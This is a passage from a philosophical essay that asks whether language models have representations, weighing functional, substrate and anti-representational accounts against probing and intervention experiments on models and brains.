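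These theorists agree that the frog represents something but disagree about what. Karen Neander, who wrote about toads, held that the toad's state represents small, dark, moving objects because it responds to them. A bee is small, dark and moving, so on her view the state is correct when a bee causes it. Shea replies that snapping persisted because such objects were usually flies, or nutritious objects, and that the state represents those instead. In the animal's normal surroundings the two descriptions pick out nearly the same things, so choosing between them requires a theory. Language models raise the same difficulty, because in their training data the true answer to a question is usually also the common one.

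Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical duplicate of himself. A strict historical theory has the odd consequence that the duplicate's states would at first represent nothing, although it would talk and act just as he did. The same would be true of a language model whose weights a random number generator had produced by chance. Jerry Fodor avoided relying on history by appealing to how causes depend on one another. Zebras and painted mules can both make someone think "zebra", but the mules do so only because zebras do, and not the other way round, so the thought represents zebras. Fodor's theory is also functional in the broad sense, since it doesn't mention what a system is made of.

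### Structural correspondence

A system can exploit more than correlations. Suppose three villages lie along a straight road, at 0, 4 and 10 kilometres from its start. A driver marks a strip of card at 0, 2 and 5 centimetres, one mark for each village. Then for any two villages

distance on the road in kilometres = 2 × distance on the card in centimetres

The distances between the marks are proportional to the distances between the villages, so the card and the road correspond in structure. The driver measures 3 centimetres between the last two marks and sets off from the second village with enough fuel for 6 kilometres.

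The same card corresponds just as well to three siblings aged 20, 24 and 30, if each centimetre stands for two years. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that any collection of things can be matched to any structure, provided that there are enough things and one is free to choose the relations between them. If correspondence alone made something a representation, everything would represent countless other things.

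Shea therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, divides this into two requirements. First, the system's processing must be sensitive to the relations among its internal states. Slight differences in colour among a person's neurons, for example, might match some pattern in the person's surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons. Second, the system's success must depend on how well those relations match the thing represented. Distances in a frog's neural activity might match the distances among some asteroids in another galaxy, but the asteroids make no difference to whether the frog eats.

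The driver's card meets both requirements. If the third mark were at 4 centimetres, the driver would take fuel for only 4 kilometres and stop 2 kilometres short of the village. The siblings' ages have no effect on the journey.

### Harding's test

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into a procedure for language models. She requires that a pattern of activations carry information about some property of the input, that the model use this information to perform a task, and that the pattern be capable of misrepresenting the property. One of her examples is a sentence with a missing verb:

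The man with the children ___ at us.

The subject is "man", so the verb should be "waves", although the nearest noun is plural. Suppose BERT, a model that fills gaps in text, gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". The hypothesis is that an activation vector h in the model represents the subject as singular.

The researcher first trains a probe g, which takes h and outputs probabilities for "singular" and "plural". The probe should be simple, because a powerful one might extract the number from information that the rest of the model can't use. Yetman compares this to a treasure hunt. If a child can follow the clues, an adult presumably can too, but a clever adult's success is little evidence that a child could follow them.

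Next she removes the information. She replaces h with an altered vector a(h) that makes the probe less certain:

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

Ideally, the probe now gives "singular" and "plural" equal probability. The alteration must also leave other information intact, so probes for other properties, such as tense, should give almost the same output as before. If the model was using the number information, it should now have trouble choosing between singular and plural verbs. In an example Harding got from an anonymous referee, the model originally puts 99% of its probability on "is" and 1% on "are". A shift to 50% each would suggest that it had been using number. A shift to 99% on "was" and 1% on "were" would not, since "was" has the wrong tense but the right number.

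The test for misrepresentation uses a sentence that the model gets wrong, with "wave" after a singular subject and "plural" as the probe's output. The researcher shifts the activations so that this output moves towards the truth:

D(p ‖ g(a(h))) < D(p ‖ g(h))

Here p is the correct distribution, which puts all the probability on "singular", and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the verb changes to "waves", a false internal state probably caused the mistake. If it doesn't, the mistake probably has another cause, perhaps a later layer that mishandles a correct state.

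Researchers have carried out versions of each step. In *Under the Hood* (2018), Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues studied an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. They used probes to decode grammatical number from its internal states and traced when and where that information became corrupted in sentences the network got wrong. When they used the probes to influence its states during difficult sentences, its accuracy rose considerably. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) found that erasing number information from newer models damages agreement, as discussed earlier.

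Harding describes her procedure as an ideal that experiments approximate. Nobody can check every plausible probe or every other property that an intervention might disturb, so the evidence comes in degrees. A successful probe can also mislead. Yetman discusses an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones from a LLaMA model's activations. The probes did well until the researchers tested them on negated versions of the statements, where some scored below chance. The probes had apparently detected some property other than truth that correlated with it in the original statements.

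Philosophers also disagree about whether the test for representation should include the possibility of error. Harding includes it because she wants representations to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Yetman leaves it out. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. A driver who reads an accurate map with the compass reversed will reliably get lost, so success also depends on the procedure that uses the map. This shows only that misrepresentation is not the whole explanation of failure. A state that could not be wrong would not represent in the demanding sense, so meeting Yetman's conditions is not quite enough for premise 3.

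### How language models do on these conditions

Yetman argues that language models have representations in at least some cases. The main rival explanation is that they retrieve stored responses, as in Block's lookup table. To test this, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 sixty examples that paired colour names with numerical codes for the amounts of red, green and blue. The examples came from one part of the spectrum, and the researchers then asked the model to name colours from other parts. The correct name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the pairs were shuffled at random. They then rotated the colour space, so that every code had an unfamiliar name but the relations among colours stayed the same. The model did about as well, at 36%. It could hardly have memorised the rotated pairs, so it must have relied on the relations among colours.

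These results are evidence against retrieval, but Yetman doesn't think behaviour alone can show that a system has representations. A woman who collects her children from school by a route she has never driven may have used a map, tried every street, or followed a rule such as taking every second right turn. One has to examine the processes inside a system to tell such explanations apart.

Yetman finds the internal evidence in experiments on a model trained on moves in the board game Othello and on Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. Anthropic's researchers used an auxiliary network to break Claude's activations into many features, one of which was active for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set this feature to ten times its normal value, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations and even described itself as the bridge. When they raised a feature for brain science,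 the model named neuroscience instead of physics as the most interesting science. The features clearly affect behaviour in ways that fit their supposed contents. But the researchers pushed them far outside their normal range, and this is weaker evidence of how the model ordinarily uses them than a small correction that repairs a mistake would be.

Goldstein and Levinstein go further and argue that language models meet the main conditions of every leading naturalistic theory. Probes show that the models' activations carry information, and interventions show that these activations cause behaviour. Some of the models' internal structures match the structures of colours and places, and some experiments suggest that the models reason with their representations in familiar ways. Goldstein and Levinstein also think training meets the requirement for selection, because it keeps weight settings that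 reduce error, much as evolution keeps traits that help animals survive. Unlike random mutation, training adjusts weights in the direction that reduces error. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that this difference doesn't matter, because both processes make it meaningful to say that a state is working properly or failing.

They concede that some results count against their view. Models that had learned that A is B often failed to infer that B is A, and GPT-4o failed simple variants of a well-known logic puzzle about what people know about each other's beliefs. They suggest that some representations in language models may be very complicated and context-dependent. They also admit that a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, might partly meet some of the conditions, though language models meet them more fully.

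The conditions are modest. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the conditions of information, use and misrepresentation to a small network whose task involves judging whether things are the same, such as whether two faces show the same expression. Part of the network carries information about whether they are the same, and the rest uses it to produce the answer. When that part has the wrong value, it is natural to say that the network misrepresents its inputs. So it would be surprising if large language models had no representations in this sense. It is much less clear what those representations are about, and Yetman takes no position on whether they concern the world or only text.

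### Grounding

A language model directly receives words, which have properties such as grammatical number, but not the planets and electrons that physics is about. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared computers to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more Chinese characters, and nothing connects them to what they stand for. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether language models are in the same position, with vectors in place of symbols. They distinguish five things that people call grounding, including links to the senses, links to other words and agreement among speakers. They argue that the important one is referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that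 referential grounding is the important kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the worry with a thought experiment. Two English speakers on separate islands talk by telegraph, and an intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It may produce sensible replies about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut, and Bender and Koller conclude that it doesn't know what the messages mean.

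One reply is that the connection exists but is indirect. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this text shapes the model's states. People also learn about quarks and ancient cities through books and instruments. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that models, unlike people, depend on such chains for everything. Williams adds that people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or false, so a word is a poor sign that the thing it names is present. This need not defeat the reply, because a learner can sometimes infer a hidden cause from its effects. Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments by Adam Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers on symbols from processes with hidden states. The networks' activations came to encode how probable each hidden state was, although the training data never included those states.

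In another reply, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill give reference a smaller role, arguing that a concept gets its meaning from how it relates to other concepts. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists, and text provides plenty of evidence about how it relates to "energy" and "friction". This is also a functional account, but it fits science poorly if meaning consists only of relations among concepts. Brahe's observations could count against Kepler's early model only because the model was about Mars and not just about other concepts.

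Teleosemantics requires that a model's states have the function of tracking the world, even if the model already has indirect causal links to it. Patrick Butlin doubts that training on text prediction can provide this function. Training rewards a model for predicting the actual next word, whether the resulting sentence is true or false. Williams illustrates the point with a model that has learned to say that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard, the model's answer would be false but would still correctly predict what people write.

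Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that post-training also rewards accuracy, which depends on the facts. In a later summary, they say that states which help a model give true answers persist through this training because they carry information about the world. Williams agrees that training on human judgements can give a model the task of producing true answers.

The frog example shows a weakness in this reply. Human raters reward answers that they believe. If they share a mistake, they reward the mistaken answer, so one could say that training selects for approval rather than truth. The two usually coincide, just as the small dark moving things that a frog sees are usually flies. Shea's approach favours truth if the raters' approval depended on the facts, for instance because they looked up the answers, but this will vary by topic. Reasoning models also receive automatic rewards, which don't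 depend on what raters believe. For example, a program that fails its tests gets no reward. Such rewards could give a model's states functions that concern mathematics or code, but they do little to show that any of its states have functions that concern Poland.

Butlin may also be asking too much of the training objective. Evolution selects only for reproduction, yet frogs have states that represent flies, because catching flies helps them live long enough to reproduce. Similarly, a model trained only to predict text might come to represent the world because doing so helps it predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively accept this for narrow domains such as board games, where the rules tightly constrain which moves can come next. If it happens more widely, the case that models represent the world doesn't have to rest on post-training.

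Adding a camera or a robot body doesn't guarantee that a model represents the world either. A model that takes in images might represent only patterns of pixels, and a language model that passes commands to a separate robot controller gains nothing from the robot's movements. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, newer robot systems are different because developers train perception and action together, so some internal states persist because they help the robot bring about the right result. They also warn that what an AI system's states represent may not match any human concept.

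### Facts or word statistics

Williams warns against inferring, as researchers often do, that a model represents the world if its activations match the world's structure. For example, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared several text-trained models' activations for colour words with a standard three-dimensional map of the colours people see. They found a modest match, with words for similar colours producing similar activations. But people use words for similar colours in similar contexts, so the statistics of text also match the structure of colour. The models may be exploiting only the match between their activations and the text, which would make the match with colour a side effect.

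Some experiments show that models are sensitive to relations among their states. Jack Merullo and colleagues studied how models answer questions about capital cities, and found that at certain layers the model adds a vector to its activations that changes its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, the answer often changed from the country to its capital, such as from "China" to "Beijing" or from "Somalia" to "Mogadishu", though the vector had no effect in 37% of cases. This is evidence that the model uses a relation between countries and capitals, but it doesn't show whether the relation is between the places or between words that people use together.

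Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a language model represents capitals or only their names. "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja". A researcher could adjust a model's activations to match the real capitals more closely, then adjust them to match the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves performance more. The researcher would measure text prediction in a model trained only to predict text, and correct answers in a chatbot trained to be accurate. If matching the real capitals improved even text prediction, that would be strong evidence that the model represents capitals and not only their names.

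The nearest existing experiment changes only one of the two structures. Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from two models' activations. When they pushed a city's activations away from its true location, the models became worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the activations towards the true location helped only a little. Williams points out that the researchers should have measured how well the models predicted text, since both had learned only by doing that, and that the researchers didn't make the comparable change to word statistics. The result shows that these activations matter for answering geographical questions, but leaves open whether they are about geography.

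### The same test for brains

Neuroscientists who say that a rat's brain represents its surroundings have to meet the same conditions. Their best-known evidence comes from place cells in the hippocampus, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular familiar place. The cells therefore carry information about location. Cells for neighbouring places also tend to have strong excitatory connections, so the network's structure corresponds to the space around the rat. According to several models of route planning, the brain runs this network while the rat is standing still and uses the connections to find the shortest way to a goal. If these models are right, the brain exploits the correspondence, but showing that it does requires separate evidence, as it would for a language model.

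That evidence is harder to get from a brain. *Use and usability* (2026) points out that information in one brain area can't guide processing in another if it doesn't reach that area or arrives too late, even if scientists can easily decode it. Researchers can record every activation in a language model, change one and run the same sentence again, but they can't do this with an animal's brain. They may not even be able to tell when the same vehicle has occurred twice. In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Mace (2025) argues that philosophers who treat neural vehicles as real rely on neuroscientists finding the same pattern of activity in different systems, although it is unclear by what measure two patterns count as the same.

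The function of an internal state is easier to establish in animals than in language models. A rat that misjudges where its food is goes hungry, so there is little doubt that some of its states have the function of tracking places rather than descriptions of places. A language model's internal states are easier to inspect, but what training selected them to track is in dispute. On a functional account, each claim about representation in a brain or a model therefore needs its own support. Someone who claims that a model represents gravity has to identify the state that represents it, show that the model uses that state, and explain what would make the state wrong.

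## Substrate accounts of representation

A functional account of representation does not depend on what a system is made of. People who think this leaves out something essential often conflate three claims. The first is that running a program cannot give a machine's states content, because content comes from the causal powers of brains. The second is that function is what matters, but brains do so much at such a small scale that silicon is unlikely to perform the same functions. The third and most modest is that the physical medium shapes the format of a representation, so brains and computers may represent the same thing in different ways.

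Only the claim about causal powers contradicts premise 2 of the parity argument, that a state represents something because of its causes, relations and uses. The claim about small-scale function could undermine premise 3, that trained models have states with the right causes and uses. The claim about format is compatible with both premises.

### Causal powers

A printed recipe has content only because people can read it. A cook's thought that the soup needs salt doesn't depend on a reader in this way, and philosophers say that it has original content. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued that no program can produce original content. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, in a room with Chinese writing and an English rulebook. People pass in questions, he matches shapes to shapes as the rules direct, and he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's. He is doing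 what a computer does, and he understands nothing. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A program manipulates symbols by their shape, without regard to what they mean.
2. Someone can follow such a program without understanding the symbols, as the man in the room does.
3. So running a program is not enough for original content.
4. Brains have original content because of their causal powers.
5. So any machine with original content needs causal powers equal to the brain's, and a program alone can't supply them.

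Searle later called his position biological naturalism. He thought brains produce thoughts much as stomachs digest food, but he left open whether some other chemistry could have the same powers. The slogan that only living matter has original content is therefore a stronger claim than his argument supports.

Critics of Searle's Chinese room argument reply that the man in the room is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still understand nothing. Whichever side is right, the functional accounts of Shea and Millikan require more than a program for representation. They also require a history in which states helped a system succeed, so two machines running the same program could represent different things.

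Searle also argued, according to a review in The New York Review of Books, that computers process information only because people, who do have minds, can interpret them that way. This argument would count against any appeal to what computers process. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, describe a circuit that illustrates the problem. Its output is 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. The circuit computes AND if 5 volts means "true", but OR if 0 volts means "true".

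The circuit's two readings, AND and OR, are much less puzzling once it is connected to something. Suppose a saw has two safety guards, each of which puts one input at 5 volts when closed, and the motor runs only when the output is at 5 volts. We can say that the motor runs if both guards are closed (the AND reading) or that it stops if at least one is open (the OR reading), and both describe the same state of affairs. The observer chooses the label, but how the voltages relate to the guards doesn't depend on the observer.

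Searle also pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and he saw no reason to think that a simulation of thinking would think. The standard reply is that a simulated calculation is a calculation. A machine that simulates someone multiplying 17 by 23 produces 391, the same usable answer the person would get.

On a functional account, a system's connections determine whether simulating representation produces real representation, as simulating a calculation produces a real calculation, or only a model of it, as with simulating rain. A simulated frog that snaps at simulated flies catches no real ones, and its states represent at most other parts of the simulation. If the same program controlled a robot that learned to catch real flies, its states could represent flies. A simulated stomach would still digest nothing if it were connected to a robot. The comparison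 with storms fits language models poorly in any case, because they don't simulate brains. They produce actual text, and the question is what their own states represent.

Searle never identified the causal powers that produce content. Without knowing what they are, researchers can only compare what brains and chips do. The claim about small-scale function concerns this comparison.

### Functions too fine for silicon

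Rosa Cao, in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), accepts functionalism and argues that it leaves less room for silicon minds than its supporters think:

1. Mental states depend on a system's functional organisation.
2. A brain's functional organisation involves much more than the all-or-nothing electrical pulses of its neurons.
3. The more jobs a part must do at once, the fewer materials can do them all.
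4. So it is unlikely that anything very different from a brain could have the same functional organisation.

Neurons respond to nitric oxide, a gas that diffuses through the surrounding tissue. Cells called astrocytes help regulate the connections between neurons, and in fruit flies they directly control startle responses. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries signals. Even the brain's colour, which has no function, may be constrained, because probably no set of green materials could do everything that greyish-pink tissue does.

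For Cao, biology matters because of what it does. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, distinguishes this view from Ned Block's, on which biology contributes something besides function.

Godfrey-Smith similarly argues in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016) that a computer can share only the coarse-grained functions of a brain, because processing information and staying alive are parts of one activity in brains. Inside a cell, water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second, and the cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions. Living systems also change slightly as a result of their own activity, whereas engineers design computers to avoid such changes.

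But Godfrey-Smith thinks a machine without a metabolism can really remember and infer, in a coarse-grained sense, though he doubts that it could have experiences like ours. Cao is agnostic, or even optimistic, about whether other materials could support very specific capacities under restrictive conditions. These concessions matter because the evidence for representation in language models mostly concerns specific capacities, such as tracking whether a subject is plural.

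Scientific reasoning is much less specific. Cao warns that a chess move is the same whether a machine speaks it or displays it only because players can translate between the two, which doesn't show that different machines found the move by the same process. A correct inverse-square law is similarly weak evidence that its discoverer reasoned as Newton did.

The difficulty for Cao and Godfrey-Smith is to say how much fine-grained detail matters. If every molecular detail counted, no two people could share a belief, and nobody could keep a belief from one day to the next. Cao discusses a related point by William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, who noticed that philosophers describe mental states coarsely and brains finely. At the level of description where an octopus and a person may both be in "pain", their brains also have a lot in common. Similarly, critics of AI cannot conclude anything about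 representation from a chip's lack of nitric oxide until someone shows that nitric oxide affects what a brain represents.

In *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, Rosenberg (2018) argues that Godfrey-Smith's account fails largely because metabolism is modular. If it is, metabolism may be easier to separate from information processing than Godfrey-Smith supposes.

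Paul Thagard makes a different argument in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022). Processing information takes energy, and the amount depends on the material, so a design that is possible in principle may be unworkable in practice. This is a good reason to doubt that anything could be a mind, but it has little bearing on language models, because they already run.

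### Replacing neurons one at a time

The best-known argument against any special role for biology starts with a single neuron. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) sets out the version about consciousness, and the version about representation has the same three steps:

1. If a surgeon replaces one neuron with a chip that does exactly the same job, what the person's states represent does not change.
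2. The surgeon can repeat this until no neurons remain.
3. So the resulting silicon brain represents what the original did.

In 1980, Zenon Pylyshyn argued against Searle using the case of a patient whose brain cells are gradually replaced with chips that perform the same functions. The patient would probably go on talking as before, but on Searle's view would at some point stop meaning anything by the words. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) makes the patient an opponent of functionalism. After the replacement, he still argues, in the same words, that electronics could not do what his brain does.

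The argument is a serious problem for Searle, who must say that a person's words lose their meaning without anyone, including that person, being able to report it. It is much less of a problem for Cao and Godfrey-Smith, because they deny that the surgeon could find such a chip. A chip that did exactly the same job as a neuron would have to respond to diffusing gases, exchange chemical signals with its neighbours and change itself as a neuron does. Godfrey-Smith thinks that if the surgeon used ordinary chips, the patient's behaviour would change more and more as the operation went on.

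Defenders can answer that a chip needn't match a neuron exactly. Brains keep working as their molecules are replaced, so a chip need only stay within the variation that brains already tolerate. Cao cites Mazviita Chirimuuta's comparison with a tornado, which keeps its spiral shape as the air in it changes. Whether brains have such stable patterns, and whether chips could sustain them, are empirical questions. The answers wouldn't settle much about language models, since none was made by copying a brain neuron by neuron.

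### Mercury, numerals and activations

A column of mercury and a digital display can both show 29 degrees. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* (2026), explains how they differ. The column represents temperature by a physical magnitude, its height, which rises as the temperature rises. If h(T) is the height at temperature T, then

if T₁ ≤ T₂, then h(T₁) ≤ h(T₂)

When the display changes from 29 to 30, one pattern of digits replaces another, and neither pattern is greater than the other. That makes the column analog and the display digital. Analog representations don't have to be continuous. A second hand that moves in ticks is still analog, because it moves further round as more time passes.

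Electronic circuits can represent numbers in analog or digital format. In an essay on computation, Maley describes an analog computer that represents 29 by 29 volts. A digital computer uses the binary numeral 11101, typically as five separate voltages of 5, 5, 5, 0 and 5. These voltages total 20 volts, as do those for 30 (11110), but the total is 25 volts for 31 (11111) and 5 volts for 32 (100000), so a larger number does not always have a larger total.

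Maley thinks that brains are probably analog computers, since many neurons fire faster as a stimulus grows stronger. He also counts exploited structural correspondences as analog, such as the one between a rat's place cells and its surroundings. In *The Physicality of Representation*, Maley (2021) concludes that if brains are analog, Marr's levels of representation and implementation are not separate in them. One can describe long addition without mentioning what the numerals are made of, but explaining how mercury represents temperature requires mentioning the height of the column, a physical property of the device.

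In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025), Piccinini also draws conclusions about the format of mental representations from the brain's hardware. He challenges Jerry Fodor's idea that people think in an inner language that the brain processes the way a digital computer processes code. Processing any representation requires a suitable architecture, such as the processor and memory of an ordinary computer, and hardware limits which architectures are possible. Piccinini argues that neural hardware doesn't support a digital architecture. He concludes that some thoughts may have a language-like structure, but that brains encode and process them nondigitally.

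Neither argument shows that representation requires neurons. Mercury, alcohol and voltage can all represent temperature in analog form, and Maley says he is not explaining what makes something a representation. The arguments do suggest that a brain and a computer could represent the same orbit in different formats, which would make different operations easy for each.

It is not obvious which format a language model uses. Its activations are numbers that computers normally hold in floating-point form, as a sign, a fraction and a power of two:

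0.15625 = +1.25 × 2⁻³

The chip encodes each part in bits, and no voltage rises steadily with the activation. The format is therefore digital on Maley's definition, which requires analog representations to use a physical magnitude.

The numbers themselves can still behave like heights of mercury. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that transformers use several formats at once. The number that identifies a token may be a mere label, so that token 5,000 is not more of anything than token 4,000. But relations between activation vectors can mirror relations between things, and attention makes use of them by computing dot products:

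q · k = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + …

For vectors of a given length, the result is greater the more nearly they point the same way.

Whether an activation vector is analog or digital depends on the level of description. *Analogue Quantum Simulation* (2023) describes neural networks as a continuous model of computation that often runs on discrete hardware, and notes that the hardware's bits are themselves continuous voltages. An activation vector is best described as digital in its physical encoding and analog in much of its mathematical structure. *The Structure of Analog Representation* allows for such hybrids, and for systems that are analog to different degrees.

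Whether a substrate is analog or discrete could affect what a system can do. Campero and colleagues report that some differential equations have solutions that analog devices can compute and discrete ones can't. Nobody has shown that brains compute such solutions, let alone that scientific reasoning requires them. The known differences are more mundane, such as how errors change a value. If 29 is stored as 29 volts and the signal drops to 28, the error is small, but if it is stored in binary as 11101 and the first digit flips to 0, the value becomes 13.

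### Arguments borrowed from consciousness

Many substrate arguments were originally about consciousness, meaning what it is like to see red or to be in pain. Campero and colleagues sort fourteen objections to conscious digital machines by Marr's levels and by how much each rules out. Some of these objections would apply equally to representation. If timing, analog processing or fine-grained chemistry affects how a system uses its states, it may also affect what those states represent.

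Some substrate accounts of consciousness don't carry over to representation. Integrated information theory, for example, ties consciousness to a system's physical causal structure, which it measures with a quantity called Φ. Campero and colleagues reproduce an example of three small networks that each give an output after eight input pulses. The networks pass through corresponding states in the same order but are wired differently, and so differ in Φ. If each controlled a machine that packs eggs in boxes of eight, each would have states that carry the same information about how many eggs had arrived, and would use those states to close the box at the right moment. On a functional account, all three could represent the number of eggs, even though their Φ differs.

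Another objection is that computation depends on what a system would have done with other inputs, while experience presumably depends only on what actually happens. This objection does not apply to representation, which also depends on what would have happened. For example, a map guides a driver because a different map would have led to a different turn.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that consciousness probably depends on being alive. Part of his case is that what a brain does is hard to separate from what it is made of, and this applies to representation for the reasons Cao gives. Another part connects experience with the way living bodies regulate themselves. Applying this second part to representation would require a further argument that a state can't stand for a planet unless it belongs to something trying to stay alive.

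Theories that give the substrate a role do not necessarily rule out conscious machines. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that if consciousness requires a certain kind of electromagnetic field, a non-biological system might generate one.

Having representations doesn't settle whether a system is conscious. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the visual cortex, can often point to objects they report not seeing. Their brains represent where the objects are, apparently without a visual experience of them. The small network that judges whether two things are the same also meets the functional conditions for representation, but few people would call it conscious.

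Searle would resist separating mental content from consciousness, because he held that all mental phenomena are at least potentially conscious. If he is right, a machine that could never be conscious could have no mental content. But his claim needs its own defence, and cognitive scientists explain much of perception and language with states that people can't bring to consciousness.

### A difference that matched function leaves over

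An experiment could in principle separate substrate from functional accounts. Suppose researchers train a digital network and a device made of living neurons to predict the orbits of planets. They match the two systems at a level of detail specified in advance: the same answers to the training problems, information in the intermediate states, effects when those states are altered, and timing to within ten milliseconds. Then they give both systems new problems, including orbits that don't fit the old pattern. If, across many matched pairs, the living devices consistently detect the anomaly and the digital ones miss it, the material affects reasoning in a way that the specified level of detail didn't capture.

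A functionalist could reply that the difference lies in some finer function. That may be true, and Cao would expect it. But someone who moves to a finer grain after every result can never be proved wrong, so both sides have to commit to a grain beforehand. They also have to leave some of the two systems' behavior unmatched, because systems that give the same output for every possible input can't differ in any reasoning that their outputs reveal.

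Searle's view is hard to test because he allowed that a machine without original content might behave exactly like a person, so he would expect no difference in its answers. *No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020) discusses a similar problem for theories of consciousness: one can replace a neural network with another that has different internal states but gives the same reports. Examining internal states helps to choose between functional theories, but Searle could accept every result of probing and intervention and still deny that the states have content.

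Such a view could be true, and the Chinese room may be a reason to believe it. But if original content makes no difference to what a system does, its absence can't explain why a language model fails to form a good hypothesis or design a good test.

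## Views that give representation little or no explanatory work

Some philosophers think that representation in general, and not just Searle's original content, does nothing to explain behaviour. When the pedestrian steps out of the cab's way, the physical causes and effects of a firing pattern seem to explain the step without our adding that the pattern stands for a cab. If these philosophers are right, building and transforming representations can't be what makes scientific reasoning work, in people or in machines, and premise 1 of the parity argument is false.

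### What the word "representation" adds

The philosopher William Ramsey developed this objection in a 2007 book. Richmond explains in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* that, on Ramsey's view, a state has to satisfy a "job description" to count as a representation. It must do something in the system that is recognisably representing, and not just pass on a causal influence. *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* (Facchin, 2026) mentions one of Ramsey's examples, the rate at which a car's spark plugs fire. The rate depends on the pedals and the cruise control, so it carries information about them, and the car's motion depends on the rate. But a mechanic can explain all this without saying that the spark plugs represent the pedals.

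Ramsey thought that many of the "detectors" in theories of brains and neural networks are relays of this kind. He accepted that a map can meet the job description, because its user works something out from the relations among its parts, as the driver with the marked card does. By this standard, a state that only signals whether a subject is singular or plural may be a relay, even if it passes Harding's test.

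Defenders of representation can answer that attributing content to a state lets us make predictions. Someone who thinks a vector represents grammatical number can predict the results of Harding's interventions before running them. Ramsey could reply that a relay for number would behave the same way. If so, the two sides expect the same results and disagree only about what to call the state.

Frances Egan gives content a modest role. She holds that a computational theory explains a capacity by specifying the mathematical function that a mechanism computes. Everyday content is a gloss, which helps us connect the computation with whatever we wanted to explain. One of her examples is Marr's theory of early vision, in which a filter helps to find sharp changes in the brightness of an image. In a much simplified version, the mechanism takes a row of brightness values b₁, b₂, … and computes, for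 each value with two neighbours,

bᵢ₋₁ − 2bᵢ + bᵢ₊₁

For the values 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, the results are 0, 40, −40, 0, and the change of sign marks the jump in brightness. Such jumps often occur at the edges of objects, so we say the mechanism represents edges. If it received loudness values from an ear instead, it would compute the same function, but we would say it represents the start of a sound. Egan treats the mathematics as part of the theory and "edge" and "sound" as part of the gloss.

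The difficulty is that we usually describe scientific achievements by their content. For example, we say that Kepler got the shape of Mars's orbit right. A theory that specified only the function his brain computed would not mention Mars, so we would need the gloss to say what the theory was supposed to explain.

Richmond also sets aside the question of what representation is, but thinks that talk of representation does more for science than Egan's gloss does. Such talk lets researchers use the structure of one domain as a model of another. When they studied the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical calculator, they treated its pin-and-slot device as representing the moon's uneven motion, and could then describe in astronomical terms how the device moves. The description is accurate only if the device's causal structure matches the astronomy. Someone who says that a language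 model represents places could similarly be claiming that geography is a good guide to how the model's activations interact.

### The Watt governor

Dynamicists explain cognition by describing how quantities in the brain, body and surroundings change together over time. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that such explanations can do without representations. His example was the device James Watt used to keep steam engines at a constant speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a metal ball. When the engine speeds up, the arms rise and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, which opens again when the engine slows and the arms fall.

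The angle θ between the arms and the spindle obeys the equation

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − r(dθ/dt)

Here ω is the engine's speed, n is the gearing between engine and spindle, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and r measures friction. The spin throws the arms outwards, gravity pulls them down, and friction stops them from swinging for ever. At a constant engine speed the arms settle where the first two terms cancel, which is where

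cos θ = g / (l(nω)²)

If the arms are 0.4 metres long and the spindle turns at 7 radians per second (about 67 revolutions per minute), then cos θ = 9.8/(0.4 × 49) = 0.5, so the arms settle at 60 degrees. If a heavier load slows the spindle to 6 radians per second, the arms sink towards 47 degrees. This opens the valve, so the engine speeds up and the arms rise again. The arm angle and engine speed are coupled, meaning that each affects how the other changes.

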